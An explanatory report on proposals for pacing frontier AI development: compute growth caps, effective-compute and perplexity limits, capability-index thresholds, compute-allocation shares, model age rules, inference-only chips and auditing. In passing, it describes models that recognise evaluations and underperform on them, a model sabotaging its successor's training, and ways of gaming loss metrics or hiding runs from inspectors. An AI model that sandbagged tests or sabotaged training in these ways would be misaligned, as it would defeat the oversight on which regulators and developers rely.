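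The comparison accounts for better chips but not for the growing number of them. Epoch AI estimates that the largest buyers' capital spending grows about 70% a year and that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At those rates, the computing power bought each year grows by a factor of about 2.2 (1.7 × 1.3). A cap that rises 1.58x a year would keep pace only if spending grew by no more than about 22% a year.

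The commenters may be right in the long run. AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output, and Epoch AI doubts that it can keep growing this quickly unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth. But an existing overhang would shrink slowly. In the running example, if spending stopped growing after three years, the allowance would gain on hardware by about 22% a year at most and need almost ten years to close the 6.8-fold gap.

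Another commenter on the proposal argues that an overhang may be worth accepting, because preventing a few defectors from exploiting it could be easier than making very powerful AI safe within a few years. That depends on governments being able to detect and stop a forbidden run, which a growth cap requires anyway.

### What happened with other technologies

AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for overhangs, cases in which an outside event such as a law or a war paused a technology while its main input kept improving, and the technology then caught up quickly. It found no good example.

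The closest example was the land speed record. No new record was set between 1939 and 1947, and significant progress resumed only in 1963. Jet engines had improved greatly in the meantime, but private buyers couldn't easily get them until after 1958. Cars with jet engines then raised the record very quickly for two years, though not quite to the old trend. AI Impacts found similar jumps in optical cables and particle accelerators, but technical difficulties had caused those pauses.

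Warship tonnage may be another case. According to a follow-up comment on a forum version of the study, *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, total tonnage seems to show an overhang for the American navy between the world wars and perhaps for the Italian navy, but not for other great powers. Rearmament before the Second World War could also explain a rapid rise in tonnage.

AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with other restrictions. In 1974, the US National Academy of Sciences called a halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The following year, a conference at Asilomar replaced the halt with strict guidelines, and the rules are still tighter than they were before 1974. Investors and talented people also leave a field that they expect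 governments to restrict.

These reasons are weaker for a growth cap. Developers could keep selling better models under it, so investors and researchers would have less reason to leave. The land speed record is also a closer analogy than it first appears, because record-breaking cars made up almost none of the demand for jet engines, so engines kept improving while the record did not change. The largest training runs are likewise a small part of the demand for AI chips.

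The historical cases also mostly concern restrictions that ended for everyone. A government lifting a cap could avoid a sudden jump by raising the allowance in steps. It could not do this with a developer that broke the cap in secret, and the study contains little evidence about that case.

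## Capping effective compute or measured capability instead of raw FLOP

Better methods allow more capable models each year under the same cap on raw FLOP. To account for this, a regulator could cap effective compute, which is raw FLOP times an efficiency multiplier. Or it could limit measured capability, using either the model's loss after pre-training or the finished model's test scores.

### Measuring the efficiency multiplier

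The multiplier comes from comparing how much compute two training recipes need to reach the same result. If last year's recipe needs 1e24 FLOP to reach a certain loss and this year's needs 4e23, the new recipe has a multiplier of 2.5. A run of 5e26 FLOP with the new recipe then counts as 1.25e27 FLOP of effective compute. Researchers can also compare recipes by benchmark score.

To confirm that the new recipe is still worth 2.5x the compute in a run at the cap of 5e26 FLOP, someone would have to train a model with the old recipe and 1.25e27 FLOP, which the cap prohibits. Regulators would instead have to extrapolate from smaller runs or infer the multiplier from models already released.

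*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives the best-known estimate of how quickly better algorithms raise effective compute. It assumes that better algorithms make each parameter and each token in the scaling law worth more over time, and finds the growth rates that best fit the data. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add up to the growth rate of effective compute. If each doubled every 16 months, effective compute would double every eight months. The study's estimate is also roughly eight months, or 2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8x a year, which most writers round to 3x. It covers pre-training only.

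Earlier estimates were lower. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, lists a doubling time of 16 months from 2020 and a less certain one of 9 months from 2022, or about 1.7x and 2.5x a year. *GATE* also describes effective compute as a simplification that leaves out many features of algorithmic progress.

### Why the estimates run from 3x to 60x a year

Later estimates are higher and much less precise. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Epoch AI, estimates about 6x a year, with a range of 1x to 50x. Scher, a researcher at MIRI, put "catch-up" progress at 16x to 60x a year.

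Epoch AI checked its estimate against the data in two ways. It looked for models that matched an earlier level of capability with less training compute than any model before them. It also grouped models whose training compute was within a factor of about 1.4 of a reference level and measured how much capability rose each year within each group. This restriction leaves few models in each group, which helps explain the wide range.

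The Chinese models from the earlier comparison show how imprecise the second method can be. Kimi K2 Thinking improved on DeepSeek's R1 by about 8 index points a year with about the same training compute. Cunningham and colleagues use a slope of about 15 points per tenfold rise in effective compute, which implies that efficiency grew 10^(8/15), or 3.4x, a year. But the error ranges of the two scores allow 4 to 13 points a year, which gives 1.8x to 7.4x. And if a tenfold rise adds only 11.4 points, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, the central estimate becomes 5x.

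Much of the gap between the 3x and 60x estimates arises because they measure different things. Loss reflects only pre-training, whereas benchmark scores also rise with RL, longer reasoning and data chosen to suit the tests. Catch-up progress measures how quickly later developers match an older leading model with less compute, partly by following that model's example.

The figure a regulator needs therefore depends on the rule. Catch-up progress overstates how fast the leaders improve, so it is the wrong figure for a growth cap on the largest runs. But it is the right figure for a threshold meant to catch every model above some dangerous level. *The Closing Window* (2026), which gives the range as 3x to 60x, is about such thresholds. It points out that regulators must keep lowering them as efficiency improves, and that dangerous models will eventually need so little compute that developers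 can train them on small clusters nobody monitors.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) suggests that efficiency may also grow more slowly under a cap, because some methods help mainly in large runs. It traces 88% of its estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes. These were the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer that language models use today, and the move to the compute-optimal ratio of data to parameters. Both help more in larger runs, and the compute used for notable models was growing about 4.1x a year, so part of the apparently steady progress in algorithms may be a by-product of scaling. However, the study's own experiments tested only six innovations, and the period it covers ends before many of the methods in current models came into use.

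### What a cap on effective compute would require

If efficiency grows by a factor of m each year, the raw allowance must be multiplied by 1.58 / m annually to keep effective compute growing 1.58x a year. The table applies this to the running example, which starts at 5e26 FLOP. The first two rows use the growth rates that Gundlach and colleagues found for small runs and for frontier runs.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Effective growth if raw compute grows 1.58x | Raw growth that holds effective growth to 1.58x | Raw allowance after 3 years |
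|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 2.4x | 1.06x | 5.9e26 |
| 2.5x | 4.0x | 0.63x | 1.3e26 |
| 3x | 4.7x | 0.53x | 7.4e25 |
| 6x | 9.5x | 0.26x | 9.2e24 |
| 60x | 95x | 0.026x | 9.2e21 |

At 3x, the largest lawful run would shrink by almost half every year, and after three years it would be about as large as Epoch AI estimates GPT-5's run was. At 60x, it would be smaller than the runs developers would have to declare under MIRI's agreement.

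Errors in the assumed rate compound, so a regulator who assumed 6x a year when the true rate was 3x would set the allowance eight times too low after three years. The range of 1x to 50x a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is too wide to guide a regulator, since it would put the allowance after three years anywhere between 2.0e27 and 1.6e22 FLOP.

Under the corrected cap, effective compute would grow 1.58x a year. At 15 index points for each tenfold rise, that adds about 3 points a year, which is a fifth of the recent pace and less than half the pace before reasoning models. Without the correction, effective compute would grow 4.7x a year and the index would rise about 10 points a year, or two-thirds of the recent pace. This agrees with the earlier estimates of progress under a raw cap.

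A shrinking allowance would also make old models more valuable. After three years at 3x, a developer could not lawfully train a new model even a sixth as large as the run it completed at the start, so it would keep the old base model and put its effort into RL and longer reasoning. Counting the compute used to train a model's earlier versions would stop this extra training, but the old model would then exceed the limit by itself, and the developer could not even train it further to correct its faults. Inspectors would also have more work, because smaller forbidden runs need fewer chips, so more companies could carry them out.

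### Who knows the multiplier, and when

Developers test a new recipe in small runs months before using it in a large one, so they know its efficiency multiplier long before a regulator does, and they have little reason to report it promptly. If efficiency grows 3x a year and the regulator's estimate is one year old, the allowance is three times too large, which equals 2.4 years of growth at 0.2 OOM a year.

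Progress doesn't follow a smooth curve either. A schedule set in January 2026 from the trend in OpenAI's loss would soon have been far behind, because of the sharp acceleration that Cotra and Denain date to February. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an OpenAI essay of 22 November 2026, Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and compute investments, and less to AI's own contribution. He thinks AI could bring an avalanche of new pre-training methods as soon as 2027.

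A multiplier measured by loss also misses gains from RL and longer reasoning. It would miss most of the 6.6 index points that DeepSeek's R1 gained over its base model, which by the same slope are worth about 2.8x the effective compute. A multiplier measured by benchmarks would include this gain, but its value would depend on the benchmark chosen, as it did for the Apple researchers' data filter.

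Effective compute has been used to decide when to test models, a weaker role than capping training. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary safety rules it adopted in 2023, required new tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute. If raw compute grows 5x a year and efficiency 3x, that would be about every six months. Errors matter less for a testing trigger than for a cap, because a multiplier that is somewhat too low only delays a test. Anthropic could also measure its own multiplier without persuading anyone else to accept it. The policy that took effect in February 2026 relies instead on safety roadmaps and on Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of the company's models.

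### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

A limit on loss doesn't need the multiplier. More FLOP, better algorithms and better data all lower the loss, so a developer that reaches the limit has to stop, whichever it used. Pachocki proposes such limits, based on "perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached some concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

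A model's loss, which is the logarithm of its perplexity, measures how well it predicts the next token. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token. Assuming natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's loss of about 0.99 means that it typically gave the correct token a probability of e^(−0.99), or 37%. GPT-4, at about 0.91, gave it 40%. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, or 47%, and Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, or about 50%. At its pace since February 2026, OpenAI would go from 0.76 to the middle of that range in about five months, compared with more than three years at the older pace.

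Eight days after Pachocki's essay, OpenAI adopted the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman wrote the statement, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The statement describes perplexity as "our closest approximation of model IQ" and calls for standards that combine it with other evaluations. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that it could still monitor its models. The statement gives no number for that threshold, and IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that Pachocki's essay doesn't settle what the milestone is or who would verify it.

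Pachocki himself lists four problems with perplexity. Companies use different test text and training data, so their figures aren't comparable. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It misses advances outside pre-training, above all chain-of-thought reasoning. And nobody knows how low a perfect predictor's loss would be.

Because the floor on loss is unknown, a schedule for lowering the limit would be hard to write. Suppose, for illustration, that the floor is 0.6. When loss fell from 0.99 to 0.91, the loss that a better model could still remove shrank by about a fifth, from 0.39 to 0.31. An equal fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would halve it. Pachocki expects small gains near the floor to bring larger leaps in intelligence, so lowering the limit in equal steps would permit bigger and bigger jumps in ability.

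Making models' losses comparable is partly an engineering problem. According to Mowshowitz, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's own text, with OpenAI's permission, and reported a loss of 0.819 per token, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The comparison worked because both companies divide text into the same tokens. When models use different tokens, loss per token can mislead. Suppose model A splits a 100-byte passage into 25 tokens with a loss of 0.80 each, and model B splits it into 20 tokens with a loss of 0.95 each. Model B looks worse per token, but its total loss is 19 against A's 20. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, therefore suggests reporting loss per byte, known as bits per byte, and agreeing on new test text.

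Even OpenAI's series may not be consistent. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for the new way of dividing text into tokens that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but doubts it.

The bigger problem with a limit on perplexity is that capability can rise while perplexity barely changes. On OpenAI's chart, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, though GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later. Yet by August 2025, GPT-5 had already scored about 24 points more than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index. A limit set in 2023 slightly below GPT-4's loss would hardly have interfered with this progress.

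Pachocki would reply that pre-training creates latent abilities and that later methods only draw them out. GPT-4 could already make productive use of chains of thought, which motivated the work that led to reasoning models. Khatri and colleagues' finding that a larger base model gained more from RL fits this view. If he is right, a perplexity limit still restricts how capable a model can become, but only after developers have spent perhaps several years getting more out of their existing base models.

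Outside reactions to the measure are mixed. Kaplan answered Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, and considers loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast a model's strength after pre-training, but says a complete pacing regime would have to make up for the drawbacks of using loss as a limit. Google DeepMind researchers cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* caution that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, considered a simple version in which nobody trains a model with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They think this would be good, though less good than other ways of pacing, and that it could be part of a better regime.

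### Limiting scores on a capability index

A composite measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index captures most of what loss misses, because a finished model's scores reflect RL, distillation and better data as well as pre-training. The table compares it with the other measures.

| Measure | Earliest time it is known | Better pre-training methods | RL | Longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw FLOP | Before the run | Missed | Depends on the definition | Missed |
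| Effective compute, measured by loss | Before the run, if the multiplier is known | Counted | Missed | Missed |
| Perplexity | During pre-training | Counted | Missed | Missed |
| Capability index | After training | Counted | Counted | Counted at the setting tested |

The drawback of this wider coverage is that neither the regulator nor the developer can know a model's index score until most of its training is done. By then, someone could already steal the model or use it inside the company. A limit on the index therefore has to either restrict what developers do with finished models or require them to test models during training and stop when the score nears the limit.

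Caparelli Piochi's objection to tests with a small reasoning budget applies here too, since a developer could later run the same model well above the limit. But a regulator that tested with a very large budget might ban a model that almost nobody would run with that much reasoning.

An index is also imprecise compared with the growth that a strict limit would allow. The difference between Kimi K2 Thinking and R1 is uncertain by 3 to 4 points either way, which is more than a year's growth at 3 points a year. Because the index is an average, a model could be exceptionally good at breaking into computers and still stay below the limit if its other scores were ordinary. Pachocki adds that benchmarks become less informative as models improve. GPT-4 had largely saturated the ones researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, whereas he expects loss to stay informative.

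The AI Futures Project gives the index a smaller role. Its plan for pacing the American frontier mainly limits how companies use their compute, and the government uses a measure such as the index to check whether those limits are working and to tighten or loosen them. An error of a few points matters less here, because the government can correct a mistaken adjustment after the next reading. The project suggests concentrating the measure on risky abilities, above all automated AI research, which would reduce the averaging problem. Amodei would go further and let thresholds block a model. According to Diario TI, he has in mind an agency like the US government's CAISI, and government or licensed testers would examine models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control.

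Companies could also manipulate either measure. Larsen and colleagues observe that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would give almost no probability to any token containing a Z, and because loss depends on the logarithm of the probability, each of these tokens would add a very large penalty. The model would look weak but still be useful. If the cap used a capability index, a company could train its model to do badly on the tests that count, or the model might recognise a test and underperform without being trained to. Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising when they are being evaluated. The AI Futures Project proposes private benchmarks, which companies can't prepare for, and further training on AI research tasks, which should bring out a model's hidden abilities. Automated auditors would also search a company's research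 for signs that it had trained a model to underperform. The project thinks these methods would probably catch deliberate underperformance, but they all require auditors to have access to unreleased models.

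## Limits on how compute is used

Under a rule that counts training FLOP, a developer can still move its chips to uses the rule doesn't count. A regulator could limit those uses instead. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing compute thresholds impose duties based only on training compute.

### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed that American frontier developers use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research. That would leave at most 5% for everything that makes models more capable, including pre-training, RL, data generation, experiments and AI agents that help with research. A developer couldn't get around the limit by moving compute from one of these to another.

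Suppose the developer in the running example starts with half of its compute in research and training, as OpenAI did in 2025. The rule cuts that share tenfold, to 5%. If the largest run still gets a fifth of the research compute, it reaches about 1.35e27 FLOP after three years, a third less than the 2.0e27 allowed by the growth cap. The rule also cuts compute for RL, experiments and research agents tenfold, while the growth cap leaves more than 98% of the developer's compute free for such substitutes. But the 5% share grows with the developer's total compute, and by the fourth year the largest run would exceed the growth cap's allowance.

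Inference for customers could still help a developer train its models, so the project proposes two further bans. Developers would agree not to buy AI-generated data, because an outside company could otherwise generate training data or RL attempts and sell them to the developer. They would also agree not to train on customer data or anything else they retain from serving customers. The first ban would probably cover RL environments that suppliers write with models, and auditors would have to judge whether a supplier's text came from a model. The second would protect customers' privacy but might slow improvements to the products they use.

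The safety share relies on publication. The project doesn't want auditors to have to separate safety research from capability research, because much research improves both and a regulator knows less about it than the company does. If a company must publish its code and results, it pays for the compute while its competitors share the benefits, so it has little reason to use this compute to get ahead. But if companies had to publish everything, they would keep their best algorithms out of the experiments, and the safety work would become less relevant. The project would therefore start the share at about 5%, let auditors approve some redactions, and raise the share only if it produced safety results without much gain in capability.

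The project also considered a customer share of 100%, which would amount to a pause. It concedes that companies could generate training data in advance and that people would keep making inference more efficient.

### How much delay the shares would bring

The August proposal modelled the 70% and 25% shares from the point when AI can fully automate software engineering. It assumed that the published safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute. The project concedes that a constant share produces most of its delay at relatively low capability levels. It would prefer the delay to come later, when models are more dangerous and also more useful for safety research.

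In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a later version of the plan, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think this is most likely too little to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the year to set up a more durable policy.

This is close to the 11 months that IFP's conversion gives for a tenfold cut in compute. ChinaTalk points out that capability rises slowly with compute, so even a large cut sets a company back less than one might expect.

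The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, so a purely American rule could not last much longer than that.

### Keeping new models out of AI research

As an alternative to the customer share, the project proposes that only models trained at least nine months earlier may conduct or assist AI research. At the recent pace of 15 index points a year, such a model would be about 11 points behind the newest one. The rule would slow progress most when AI contributes most to its own improvement, so people who doubt that AI can speed up research would expect to lose little by accepting it. The public would also get new models before their developers used them for research, and a model capable of sabotaging its successor's training would have to wait before working on it.

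In the project's model, progress is faster than under the minimum shares at low capability levels and slower at high ones. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), a forum post by two of the project's members, rates a cap on research compute as about as effective as an age rule or slightly more so. It rates a combination above either alone, because the cap slows progress immediately and the age rule has more effect later.

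Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days is a shorter version of the same idea. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, compares several delays using the AI Futures Project's model:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day waiting period | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
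| 14-day waiting period, which Anthropic is trying | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

These are medians of wide distributions. The first row is based on the generous assumptions that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of pre-training delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. The waiting periods achieve less if AI speeds up its own development only weakly.

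The age rule doesn't limit training compute, so a developer could still use all its spare chips for RL or overtraining. The rule restrains distillation only if writing training data counts as assisting research. Under that reading, every teacher must be at least nine months old, which would also slow the loop in which a model learns from its own long reasoning. RL would need an exemption, because the model in training writes its own attempts and is always too new.

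The project would like further exemptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop them if they made the rule too complicated or easy to abuse.

### Chips that can't train

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" in a working paper. *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA de vanguardia*, by three of them (Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday), summarises the plan for general readers. Governments would stop production of chips that can train frontier models. Factories would instead make inference-only chips, which can run approved models but can't practically train new ones. In some designs, the chip has the model's architecture and weights built into its circuits. As these chips became available, governments would phase out the older ones.

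Holliday explains in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that an inference-only chip restricts the operations needed for training and specialises in the ones inference uses. A fleet of these chips could still run long chains of thought and large groups of agents, but it could not do RL updates, distil a student model or overtrain a small one. Relying on these chips would also avoid most of the hardware overhang, because if the agreement collapsed, countries' many chips would be of little use in a training race.

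The researchers claim the pause could last a decade or more because very few companies can make advanced chips. The Dutch firm ASML supplies all the most advanced lithography machines and depends on mirrors from one German company. Large training runs are also hard to hide. Fithian thinks training GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months.

The claim depends heavily on how fast training efficiency grows. If it grew 3x a year, matching Astra in the same time would take about 400 chips after five years and only two after ten. At 1.5x a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues found for small runs, it would take about 13,000 chips after five years and 1,700 after ten. The researchers care mainly about runs well beyond Astra, which would need many more chips. Even so, after ten years of 3x growth, inspectors would have to look for very small clusters.

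Efficiency would probably grow more slowly under the pause, since few researchers could run training experiments. But the plan includes internationally governed preserves where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared, transparent work, and methods found there could spread. Eichengreen and colleagues accept that defection becomes easier to hide as algorithms improve. They rely on monitoring and on each country's fear of losing more later if the agreement breaks down.

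The full ten years would require both the United States and China to take part, a thorough census of existing chips and strict monitoring of chip factories. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the old chips weren't training anything during the changeover, and Fithian says the tools for this are still in development. People could keep using existing models, perhaps more cheaply. But the companies whose models were approved could become monopolists unless governments regulated them. A chip with built-in weights would also keep any fault in its model for as long as it was in use.

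### Acting only after a threshold

The Institute for Progress (IFP) would impose restrictions only if automated research became dangerous. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest that the government set thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI faster.

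This approach avoids slowing AI for a danger that may never appear, and Fist and colleagues aren't certain that pacing is worth its drawbacks. Its weakness is that it takes time to prepare. They say the strategy will be impossible without work now on disclosure, government expertise and verification. One bill they discuss, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would have developers regularly send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

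The table compares the effects of each rule.

| Rule | Substitutes it restrains | Substitutes it leaves free | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | RL, distillation, data generation, experiments, automated research | Longer reasoning for customers; efficiency gains from the remaining research | More capacity for current models; better ones arrive later |
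| Nine-month age rule | Automated research; possibly distillation from new models | RL, overtraining, human-led research, longer reasoning | New models still reach them first, but later ones take longer |
| Inference-only chips | Everything that changes a model's weights | Longer reasoning, repeated sampling, agents, tools | Existing models only, except for what the preserves produce |
| IFP's reallocation | The riskiest automated research, after a threshold | Everything before the threshold; ordinary development after it | None before the threshold; wider use of existing AI after it |

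### Which inference counts as training

Each of these rules has to distinguish inference for customers from inference for making better models. RL attempts and generated training data are both model output, and a chip does the same kind of work to produce them as to answer a customer. An auditor who sees only the computation can't tell the two uses apart, so the classification has to depend on what happens to the output.

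Larsen and Dean propose that companies record all their compute in a database and classify each job by its purpose. Their capabilities category includes training, experiments, data generation and any internal inference that supports these. The company first classes RL attempts, internal coding agents and tests of models as internal inference, then divides them by whether they make models more capable. The database also records whether inference for customers feeds into training. If it does, it counts as capabilities work, even if the company paraphrases the text before training on it.

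In one illustration of a company that isn't slowing down, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research, 19% serves customers, and another 2% serves customers but also feeds into training. Counting that 2% as capabilities brings the reported share for capabilities to 66%.

Output produced for one purpose can later be used for another. If a customer pays to have a model fix a program, the job is recorded as serving customers. If the developer trains on the successful fix six months later, the same tokens become training data and the original record is wrong. An auditor could catch this by tracing training data back to its sources. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes a related check, in which inspectors log and review training data for prohibited improvements. The AI Futures Project's bans are simpler to audit because the auditor only has to find out whether any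 customer data or purchased AI-generated data went into training, not how much.

Counting purchases is a less restrictive option. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting teacher models, data creation and services that a developer buys. It recommends separate limits for money and compute. A developer may not know how much compute a supplier used, but its payments to the supplier are easy to audit. Human-written data costs a lot of money but takes no compute. The paper would exempt work that only reduces risks if the developer gives a justification that auditors can check, but it acknowledges that safety and capability are often hard to separate.

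Larsen and Dean also find it hard to define capabilities compute precisely, but they think the exact boundary matters little as long as a company can't gain much capability from compute that falls outside it. In their basic method, companies would publish their figures perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that they had classified as outside capabilities research. Larsen and Dean consider this too weak to verify a slowdown, but argue that further auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to mislead the auditors. If that means 6% of all compute, the error could exceed the 5% that the August proposal leaves for capabilities. A rule that left 15% or 20% would be easier to enforce.

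Customer privacy makes auditing harder. Under some contracts, the developer keeps no transcript of what a customer asks or receives. The log then records only the account, the model and the number of tokens, so auditors can't read the exchange to check what it was for.

Auditors also have to see nearly all of a company's chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that even a waiting period, which doesn't mention compute, needs an audited account of compute, because the rule fails if prohibited work can run on unmonitored chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* adds that running a model takes relatively few chips. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor virtually every relevant cluster to be confident that nobody was using a capable model for restricted research.

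Records of chip use may still not show what the work was for, but people inside the company can provide that context. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a scheme in which American and Chinese inspectors could enter frontier companies' offices and read their messages, work logs, code and compute records. This access would probably let them verify quite detailed rules, including limits on post-training, but each company would have to open its work to inspectors from a rival country.
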